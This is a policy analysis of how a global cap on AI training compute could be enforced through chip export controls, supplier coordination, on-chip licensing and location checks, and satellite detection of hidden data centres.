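American controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a real test of supplier compliance. Suppliers have generally followed the letter of the rules. After October 2022, Nvidia stopped selling its restricted chips in China and offered slightly slower ones, which the US government described as "nearly comparable" for training but did not restrict until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of these slower chips, the H800, and R1 performed so well that its release caused American technology shares to fall sharply.

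Setting the limit chip by chip was a mistake because it let Nvidia design a product just below it. A cap on a cluster's total computation would be harder to avoid this way, because a buyer who linked more of the slower chips would reach the same limit. But the seller would then have to know how the buyer was using the chips, which is much harder to establish than a product's specifications.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all of those were H100s, their combined peak would be 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which exceeds Aguirre's speed limit for a single AI system. This comparison overstates the danger, because smuggled chips go to many buyers in small batches, and a developer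 would have to gather them in one place. But the suppliers' sales records cannot prove that a cap is holding if nobody knows within a factor of ten how many chips have been smuggled past the controls.

The most ambitious American scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect. The departing Biden administration issued it in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, though it exempted 18 close allies from most of the restrictions, and it set quotas for many other countries. It would also have controlled the weights of some of the most advanced models. Industry and American partners and allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026.

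The failed diffusion rule is the closest precedent for a global limit imposed by one supplier state. It extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, and the repeal kept that worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States therefore still has some of the legal rules that such a limit would need. But an outgoing administration wrote the diffusion rule, and the countries facing quotas had no say in it. A compute cap that was the same for every country would probably cause less resentment than tiers, although governments hoping to build their own AI industries could still object.

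American policy has also reversed several times on individual chips. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. In July it said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 it made it possible to export the H200, which Tang and Tran describe as about six times as powerful as the H20. Exports to China may reach half of what Nvidia ships to American users, and some researchers estimate that the total could reach just under a million chips.

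An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a million of them would reach about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Aguirre's limit for a single system. At 40% utilisation, they could reach his training limit of 10^27 operations in 29 days. Nvidia would not have broken any rule by selling them. Suppliers can only enforce the policy their governments choose, and that policy changed twice in nine months. Allies that had accepted lost sales and Chinese anger to support the earlier controls now have less reason to trust that the next ones will last.

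### The rule on remote access

The United States' November 2026 rule comes closer to a compute cap than the earlier controls, because its licence requirement depends on how much computing a data centre provides to companies from China and other listed countries. The rule measures this in "total processing performance", the speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and sets the threshold at 12 million. For 16-bit numbers, that is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 750 H100s. Aguirre's plan would begin reporting at 10^18 FLOP/s, only a third higher.

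According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds up the capacity of separate data centres if their owner has linked them to work as a unit. It covers later changes of use, so a data centre whose chips were bought to serve local customers may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese company, even if its current owner had no part in the purchase.

A customer might still divide its work among unconnected providers. Some of the experts Tang and Tran consulted said if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be a tenth as high. That would lower the November rule's threshold to about 75 H100s, and cloud companies would have to watch many more ordinary customers, including universities and start-ups.

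The rule is also meant to control chips already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government cannot easily take back a chip in Malaysia, but it can refuse to let the owner buy the next generation. This threat would work well on a cloud company that has to keep up with its competitors, but it would do little against a developer that already had enough chips to break the cap.

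Host governments are under pressure too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. The United States could use similar threats to extend a compute cap without a treaty. However, the rule took effect only on November 19, and it is too early to tell whether data centres will comply or whether the US government will carry out its threats. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute.

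### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, the day BIS announced the remote-access rule, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, to enforce their national policies more strongly, and to cooperate through five proposed working groups.

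The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The Netherlands is a member, and the EU signed the group's founding declaration in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that by then the members also included Kazakhstan, Costa Rica and Argentina. Taiwan has only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

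The ten governments that signed the declaration on AI supply chain security in San Francisco did not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, said that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, but that some EU members feared the American rules were too broad and would limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

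Even with Dutch and Taiwanese signatures, the declaration would not bind suppliers to a compute cap. It sets out principles and working groups, but no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports. Signing it also did not protect a country from American controls. Singapore joined the same day the United States announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going there. The declaration could still help a future cap, because it gives officials from most of the important supplier states a regular place to meet.

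### The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent

Suppliers of nuclear technology have coordinated much more closely. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which by then had 15 members, published common guidelines for nuclear exports.

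The guidelines include a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment that members should export only if the buyer accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government carries them out through its own export law. Most countries are not among the group's 48 members, but nearly all the countries that sell reactors are, so a country that wants to buy one generally has to accept the group's terms.

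Chip suppliers could copy this arrangement by agreeing on a list of AI chips and chipmaking machines and selling them only to buyers who accepted the cap and some form of inspection. They would have an advantage, since the leading AI chips have fewer makers than nuclear equipment does.

The nuclear group has also had failures. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan built a smuggling network that bought parts from companies in several countries and supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The group's members decide by consensus, and in 2008 the United States persuaded them to exempt India from the requirement to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection, although India had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar exemption for a favoured ally would harm a compute cap more than India's harmed nuclear controls, because one exempt country with enough chips could host developers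 from everywhere else.

Companies that sold nuclear equipment also did not have to verify its use themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970, and an international agency already had inspectors who could visit reactors. The precedent supports the idea that a few suppliers can set terms for buyers around the world, but it gives much weaker support to Aguirre's claim that chip companies could do most of the verification.

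The Nuclear Suppliers Group is also a precedent for restraining other countries. Its members include the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, all of which have kept their nuclear weapons.

### Limiting the suppliers' best customers

The chip controls in place since 2022 keep chips from a rival, China, while a compute cap would also have to restrain American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These developers and the cloud companies that serve them are among the chipmakers' best customers. Nvidia's compliance with the rules on China is therefore poor evidence that it would willingly police its largest buyers at home.

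The existing rules favour those buyers. An exporter selling H200s to China must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users. The licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries in the November rule does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States if the seller files certain reports. A cap that kept such exemptions would let the leading developers move their largest training runs abroad.

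American export law does not cover a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas, but a chip that TSMC ships from Taiwan to Texas is an export from Taiwan. Taiwan could in theory make the shipment conditional on the American buyer's compliance with a cap. It would be very unlikely to do this against the US government's wishes, since it relies on the United States for weapons and protection. In practice, the United States would have to pass a domestic law before the supplier conditions were introduced, as Aguirre assumes.

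Some suppliers would have a conflict of interest even under such a law. Google designs TPUs, runs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. If chip suppliers had to enforce the cap, Google would be checking its own compliance. Nvidia does not develop the leading models, but it has invested in OpenAI, which buys large amounts of computing on Nvidia chips. A government would need auditors who did not depend on either company.

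### Why suppliers would comply or resist

A supplier's best reason to comply is that the law requires it and binds its competitors too. If Nvidia alone refused to equip very large clusters, AMD could take the orders, but no supplier would lose customers to the others if all of them had to refuse. A single rule might even be less disruptive than the changing product limits of the past four years, which have repeatedly forced Nvidia to redesign or withdraw chips.

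A high cap might also cost chip suppliers less than it seems. Under Aguirre's speed limit, a cloud company could still buy millions of chips to serve separate customers. The loss would come from training clusters that developers no longer needed and from investors who expected AI to keep growing without limit. A cap as low as MIRI's would threaten far more of the business, because it would rule out models as large as those customers already use.

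Suppliers that wanted to resist would probably use the methods that have worked before. Their protests helped stop the diffusion rule, and they could again argue that a limit would give the market to foreign competitors. They could also design products that comply with the wording of a cap but weaken its effect, as Nvidia did with its slightly slower chips. Foreign customers might also object if the seller could still switch off their hardware.

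The argument about foreign competitors has some merit. Tang and Tran warn that each new condition on American chips gives buyers another reason to look elsewhere, and that controls can shorten how long other countries depend on American technology. China, which makes its own chips, is the clearest case. Even after the United States agreed to license the H200, Beijing reportedly required some buyers of foreign chips to buy domestic ones too. A compute cap could push other governments the same way, especially if they believed its real purpose was to protect American companies.

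Most of those governments would have no other source of advanced chips in the near term. A new chip company in India or Brazil could hire designers, but it would need TSMC, Samsung or Intel to make its most advanced processors. If it built its own factory, it would need machines from ASML. Japan has a better chance of becoming another source, because its company Rapidus already has an EUV machine from ASML and plans to start mass production of advanced chips in 2027. Buyers could therefore escape the cap fairly quickly only if an existing chipmaking country stayed outside it.

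Outside China, the smallest group of governments that could reliably limit the supply of new advanced chips is the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Japan would have to join them once Rapidus could make AI processors in quantity. The smallest group of companies that would have to be bound is ASML, TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Nvidia, AMD, Google and any new chip designer could be left out because they need TSMC, Samsung or Intel to make their advanced chips.

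## Making chips report and limit their own use

A condition of sale is hard to enforce once the buyer has the chips. The supplier would keep some control if the chips recorded their own use, or stopped working without its permission. Other products already work this way. Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone, and Intel has sold data-centre processors with features that stay off until the customer pays for them. Aguirre wants to use the same technology to enforce a compute cap.

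### A secret key in each chip

All the proposed mechanisms use public-key cryptography, which works with pairs of matching numbers called keys. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip, where even the owner cannot read it, and publishes or stores the matching public key. The chip signs messages with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

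A chip can also store its manufacturer's public key and use it to check the manufacturer's signature. Many devices have a feature called secure boot, which blocks firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) without this signature. If a supplier writes a usage limit into signed firmware, the owner cannot simply delete it.

### Signed reports of use

A chip with a private key can sign a record of the software it loaded or the number of operations it performed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing such records for AI training. In EQTY Lab's version, keys in the server's main processor and in the AI chip sign a list of the software present at the start. A temporary key signs any code or data the developer loads later. An auditor can compare the signatures with the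 developer's logs.

A count from each chip would still not show which model the work was for. A developer could say that 80% of its data centre was serving customers when the whole building was training one model. It could also present one long training run as several unrelated shorter ones.

Petrie and Aarne propose sending the count with the data. Each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to the data it holds. It sends this log with its results, and the receiving chip merges the entries into its own log, keeping the higher figure when both logs have an entry for the same chip. This is close to an automatic version of Aguirre's compute causal graph.

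The log has to keep entries separate to avoid double counting. Suppose one group of chips performs 6 × 10^26 FLOP and passes the result to a second group, which performs another 3 × 10^26 and sends it back. If each group kept only a running total, the first would add its own 6 × 10^26 to the 9 × 10^26 it received and report 1.5 × 10^27, which is over Aguirre's limit, even though the true total of 9 × 10^26 is under it. A log with a million entries would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the data AI chips normally exchange.

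A developer could evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, saving the half-trained model, and loading it into another cluster as if it were new training data. To prevent this, an auditor could vouch for the origin of large data sets, or the chips could accept data of unverified origin only after a long delay. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait at each restart, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

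### Licences that run out

Reports reveal a violation but do not stop it. A chip that needs a fresh licence to keep running can enforce the limit directly. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the steps:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes the number to the governor.
2. The governor signs a licence that is valid only for that number and returns it.
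3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip stops by default because an owner could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but cannot produce a licence without the governor's key.

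An H100 running at peak speed performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so a training run at Aguirre's limit would use around 12 million one-day licences. The governor could count the licences it issued to each company and stop issuing them before the total reached the limit.

An owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Very short licences would mean more work for the owner, and an interrupted connection could shut down a data centre that had done nothing wrong. As a compromise, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers as a backup. Some owners keep their most sensitive data centres off the internet and may object to sending out any data, even the roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers that his design requires.

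### Limits on which chips can connect

A licence for one chip does not show how many other chips it is working with. Keep the Future Human therefore proposes a list of permitted connections. The owner declares which chips need to exchange data, and the governor approves the list. Each chip then encrypts its output and gives the decryption key only to approved chips, so other chips could not read the output.

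A list of 1,000 H100s would cap a cluster at Aguirre's threshold for remote permission. A developer who wanted a larger cluster would have to ask for a longer list. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between neighbouring H100s would use about 3% of the chips' computing power, while encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would use about 0.5%.

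The list limits how fast a cluster can compute, but not how long it can run. Two approved clusters could also take turns training the same model, passing it between them as an ordinary file. A limit on total FLOP would therefore also need the travelling log.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A station at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. If the reply arrives after time t, the signal has travelled at most ct there and back, where c is the speed of light, so the chip is within ct/2 of the station. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. *Keep the Future Human* gives a looser bound of ct, which doesn't account for the return journey.

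Real replies take longer, because light is slower in optical fibre and network equipment adds delays. A delay can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's private key and use it to reply from somewhere closer.

A single distant station often can't locate a chip precisely enough to be useful. If a station in Taipei received a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be in Taiwan or in Shanghai, nearly 700 km away. A reply within one millisecond would mean the chip is within 150 km of the station. Several stations can narrow the area further.

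A location check can show that someone has moved a chip, but not what the chip is computing. Under a cap, it would mainly help a governor compare chips with a register. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the governor could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that is not where its owner registered it.

### What existing chips can do

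Aguirre's statement that current chips are good enough for a first version depends on what has to change. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding controls:

| Change | Works on chips already sold? | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Yes | Signed records of code and data | The owner can run other software without records |
| New firmware | Yes, if the manufacturer signs it | Licences that expire | Experts with physical access may get around it |
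| An added or replaced component | Yes, one server at a time | Independent checks on memory, power use or network traffic | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| New circuits in the AI chip | No | The best access to data and the strongest protection | Takes years to design and to replace older chips |

Good evidence supports Aguirre's view. Nvidia's AI chips reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small processors that manage the rest of the chip, and new firmware could use some of them to check licences. Petrie had already designed a licensing system that would run on existing security hardware. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips in several data centres. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

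Most owners have no reason to install firmware that can shut down their chips. An H100 installed in a data centre in 2024 would presumably keep running on its old firmware. The supplier could refuse repairs or future sales, but that would put pressure only on owners who still needed them. Installing the new firmware before chips leave the factory would be easier and would not require a new chip design.

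The first version would also lack some features a cap needs. In April 2025, Nvidia's system for protecting and attesting to work on its chips covered only a single server, while a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia did not claim the system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this protection may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They do not think it would stop a capable government with unrestricted access to the chips.

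Aguirre is therefore right about a first version, if that means licences and rough location checks on chips newly sold to commercial customers. Rival governments could not rely on a limit that used current chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne propose a stronger system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). It would add a "guarantee processor", a small, separate processor that checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the chip and the processor from tampering. The system is flexible because authorised parties could update the rules after the chip is sold.

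The guarantee processor would check a developer's work inside the data centre and issue a signed certificate that the work had complied, so the developer would not have to show its code or data to an auditor. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the processor. It could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations to confirm that the developer had described them correctly.

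Petrie and Aarne think the best place for a guarantee processor on existing machines is the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can replace these cards, and Amazon already uses its own as a security barrier between customers.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which is enough to check how the owner has used the chip so far. A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. A promise about future use would require the tamper-responsive type, because otherwise an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could remove the controls.

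Very little of this exists yet. The full guarantee processor, the travelling log and the automatic checks are still designs, though a FlexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard, but these protect cryptographic equipment. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which an enclosure would have to release without leaving an opening for tampering.

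Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. They estimate that its four main projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, not including the work to combine them. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing on-chip metering is good enough for governance, so deployment by that date now looks very unlikely.

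Building the system into AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034.

### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's off-switch has a narrower purpose. It makes the licence requirement much harder to remove, but doesn't examine what a chip is computing. Petrie would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own licence check. Each block would control some minor but essential operation, such as routing data or adding numbers, and would stop it when the licence ran out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

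Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. The paper presents a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but no working chip. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty one could block a customer's legitimate use of a chip.

He designed the off-switch mainly to resist a secret project that has a budget of around $1 billion and is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Whether that is secure enough depends on the cap. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 unlocked H100s would need about eight years to reach Aguirre's training limit but less than three days to reach MIRI's, so enforcing MIRI's lower cap would require much better protection on each chip.

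### Who holds the governor's key

Aguirre's default governor, which signs the licences, is the company that sold the chip. This would be simple to set up, since the company already signs the chip's firmware. But Nvidia has to obey American law, and a foreign buyer would reasonably assume that the US government could order it to stop issuing licences. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would support that assumption.

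The government of the country where the chip is located could hold the key instead. That would protect the country from foreign interference but would not reassure other countries, because a government that wanted to break the cap could license its own developers to do it.

Keep the Future Human briefly suggests sharing the key, so that a licence needs signatures from some number of several governors. The number matters a great deal. Suppose five governments each hold a key:

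| Signatures needed for a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip | What one government could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Keep any chip running |
| 3 | 3 | Neither keep a chip running nor stop it |
| 5 | 1 | Stop any chip |

If one government's signature is enough, no country has to fear a shutdown by its rivals, but a single government can help a developer break the cap. Requiring all five to sign prevents this, but lets any of the five shut down the others' data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest the single signature as a protection against abuse, and the power to stop chips as a way for countries that are behind in AI to make the leaders slow down or share their technology.

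One solution is to require different numbers of signatures for different decisions. Any one government could renew an ordinary licence, but changing the cap would require signatures from most or all governments. The chip would have to enforce the cap itself, so that an ordinary licence could not authorise a run above it, and that requires something like FlexHEG. With the simpler off-switch, a government able to issue licences on its own could issue as many as it liked.

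Governments would probably also have to agree on the key holders before manufacturing began. Petrie's main design builds the public keys permanently into the circuits, which prevents tampering but makes it hard to add a new government later. FlexHEG would let the existing key holders change the list, but a country without a key would have to trust them to add it.

Many buyers would care more about who can disable their chips than about the technical design. A hospital or bank may accept that Nvidia can do so, just as it accepts remote control over other software. A government planning to run its army or tax system on AI is much less likely to accept the US government having sole power to disable its chips.

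### Whether buyers could trust the chips

Even a shared key would not satisfy a government that suspected a hidden way around it. This suspicion has some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend publishing the design so outside experts can examine it. If rival blocs still could not agree on one design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when the two gave matching answers. This might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%. It would also let either bloc disable the chips by making its own processor give wrong answers.

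A factory could also secretly change some of the chips it makes. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample, perhaps one chip in a thousand, and imaging it in detail. If a factory had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 10,000 altered chips, the chance would exceed 99.99%. Sampling would work well against cheating on the scale needed to break a high cap, as long as the images revealed the change.

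A stolen signing key would be worse than a few altered chips, because the thief could issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, every chip that relied on it would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. These measures reduce the risk, but a single system that can stop most of the world's AI chips would still be an attractive target.

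Aguirre expects people to object that this is surveillance. He replies that the governor needs only usage figures, not data or models, and that owners could inspect the reporting software to confirm that it sends nothing else. Usage figures can still be sensitive, because they could show how much computing a company was putting into its next model. A governor that approved every connection would also know the layout of every large cluster. FlexHEG could keep more of this private by checking most rules inside the data centre. Aarne and Petrie add that if a system only verifies, owners would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse, although refusing would look suspicious.

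Customers might prefer chips without controls, so every supplier would have to be bound by the same requirement. Petrie and Aarne aim for an added cost of 1% to 2% in ordinary use and think buyers might tolerate 5% if regulations required it. Some of the hardware could attract buyers, because AI companies would use similar enclosures to stop thieves from copying their models. But the off-switch itself doesn't benefit most buyers, so they would still choose a chip without one if they could.

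### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require one of these mechanisms, the location check, or an alternative to it. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported advanced chips have a security mechanism that could show whether someone had diverted them.

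The department could choose a signal from the chip or accept periodic inspections. Rehman points out that predictable inspections would give a smuggler time to prepare. The bill would require reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in an approved place, or when there was evidence of tampering. It would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Such a record would be useful for a compute cap.

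The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America, Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If his account is accurate, the main obstacle to location checks is commercial or political, at least for Nvidia.

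The Chinese government objected in July to a plan to add this bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill, released on December 8, includes all three measures, but both chambers still have to vote on it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

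If the final law keeps the committee's deadlines and takes effect this month, the first mechanisms would become mandatory by December 2027. The department would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger ones and up to two more years to require them, though it could decide not to.

The act would be a modest step towards a compute cap. It would give suppliers experience tracking chips after a sale, but it would not require chips to count operations or stop at a limit. Like other export rules, it would not affect an American developer using chips in the United States.

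A first version of on-chip limits for commercial customers needs only the US government and the companies that control the firmware of the leading AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Google. These designers were not essential for limiting the supply of chips, but they are here because the chips run only firmware that the designers have signed. A rival power would accept the chips only if at least one government outside the American alliance also held a share of the governor's key.

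## Finding the chips that already exist

Conditions of sale and on-chip limits mainly cover new chips, and millions of AI chips are already running without either. A developer with enough of these chips could break a compute cap without dealing with a supplier again. Enforcing the cap therefore requires finding them, and the countries where they are located can help or obstruct the search.

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 20.2 million H100s. One per cent of that stock has a peak speed twice Aguirre's limit for a single AI system. At 40% utilisation, that one per cent would reach his training limit of 10^27 FLOP in under five months.

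*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the source of MIRI's draft agreement, argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. This is a reply to the objection that old chips will soon make up only a small share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in both 2026 and 2027, the chips of 2025 would provide only a ninth of the total by the end of 2027. Old chips eventually become too slow for the most advanced AI, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates suggest this takes about three or four years.

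### Why detection would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break a limit has to be under control. They divide enforcement into preventing escape, preventing uncontrolled acquisition and detecting hidden capacity.

To keep operators from evading the limit, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch each monitored data centre, instruments would measure its power use and network traffic, and auditors would rerun some of the declared work. If doubts remained, the operator could cut power to every chip in the building.

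Preventing uncontrolled acquisition requires tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. So few factories can make these chips that governments could halt production as a last resort.

Detecting hidden capacity has no such last resort, because nobody can switch off a data centre they have not found. It also becomes much harder as the limit falls, because breaking a lower limit takes fewer chips, which fit in a smaller building, and a much larger number of ordinary buildings look like it. The other two problems also become more expensive at a lower limit, but they concern chips and factories that the authorities already know about. A secret chip factory might eventually become feasible too, but it would still be larger and easier to spot than a hidden data centre at the same limit. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail first.

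The search would at least be finite if every new chip went into a monitored data centre, because investigators would then have to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### What researchers have counted and located

Koopmanschap and Barten take their global figures from Epoch AI. Their figure of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" appears to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The number of physical chips is different because some are slower than an H100 and others are much faster.

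Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million to a named company. Its researchers estimated sales from the revenue that chip companies report, then divided them among the buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. Nvidia, for example, has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. The researchers did not follow individual chips, but their estimates are probably reliable for the largest buyers, since five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total.

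Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as a single group, own 1.12 million, and everyone else owns 3.36 million. Many of these owners are ordinary smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single site of that size would use about as much power as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, so any hidden chips are almost certainly spread over many smaller sites.

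Smugglers probably hold or have sold a good part of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on court cases and news reports about chips leaving legal channels, and the other on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The paper assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it.

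It is also not possible to locate a chip from its owner alone, since American companies often build data centres abroad. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15% of the stock of chips. Its researchers find possible sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then estimate each site's capacity from images, building permits and company documents.

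The 15% figure covers only what a small research group had found by then, so it isn't an upper limit on what could be found. The project began in 2025 with 13 sites in the United States. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by late November it had reached 96 sites. The remaining compute will be harder to add because the project started with the largest sites.

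Customs records give a rougher picture of where the remaining chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The US share is well above the 54% that Richardson and colleagues cited. On either figure, most of the search would take place in the United States, which is also the country that is supposed to start the cap.

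### How small a data centre satellites can find

Satellites can find a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s produce about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, but they can fit in a building as small as 2,000 square metres. To remove that much heat, a building that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on small buildings. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

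Smaller data centres lose this distinguishing feature. The times in the last two columns assume 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, in greater numbers | 290 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 8 years | 3 days |
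| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 79 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 790 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW and may fail below that. Their evidence is an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those used only 3.2 MW, so the test provides little evidence about sites just below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one open-source analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find much smaller sites.

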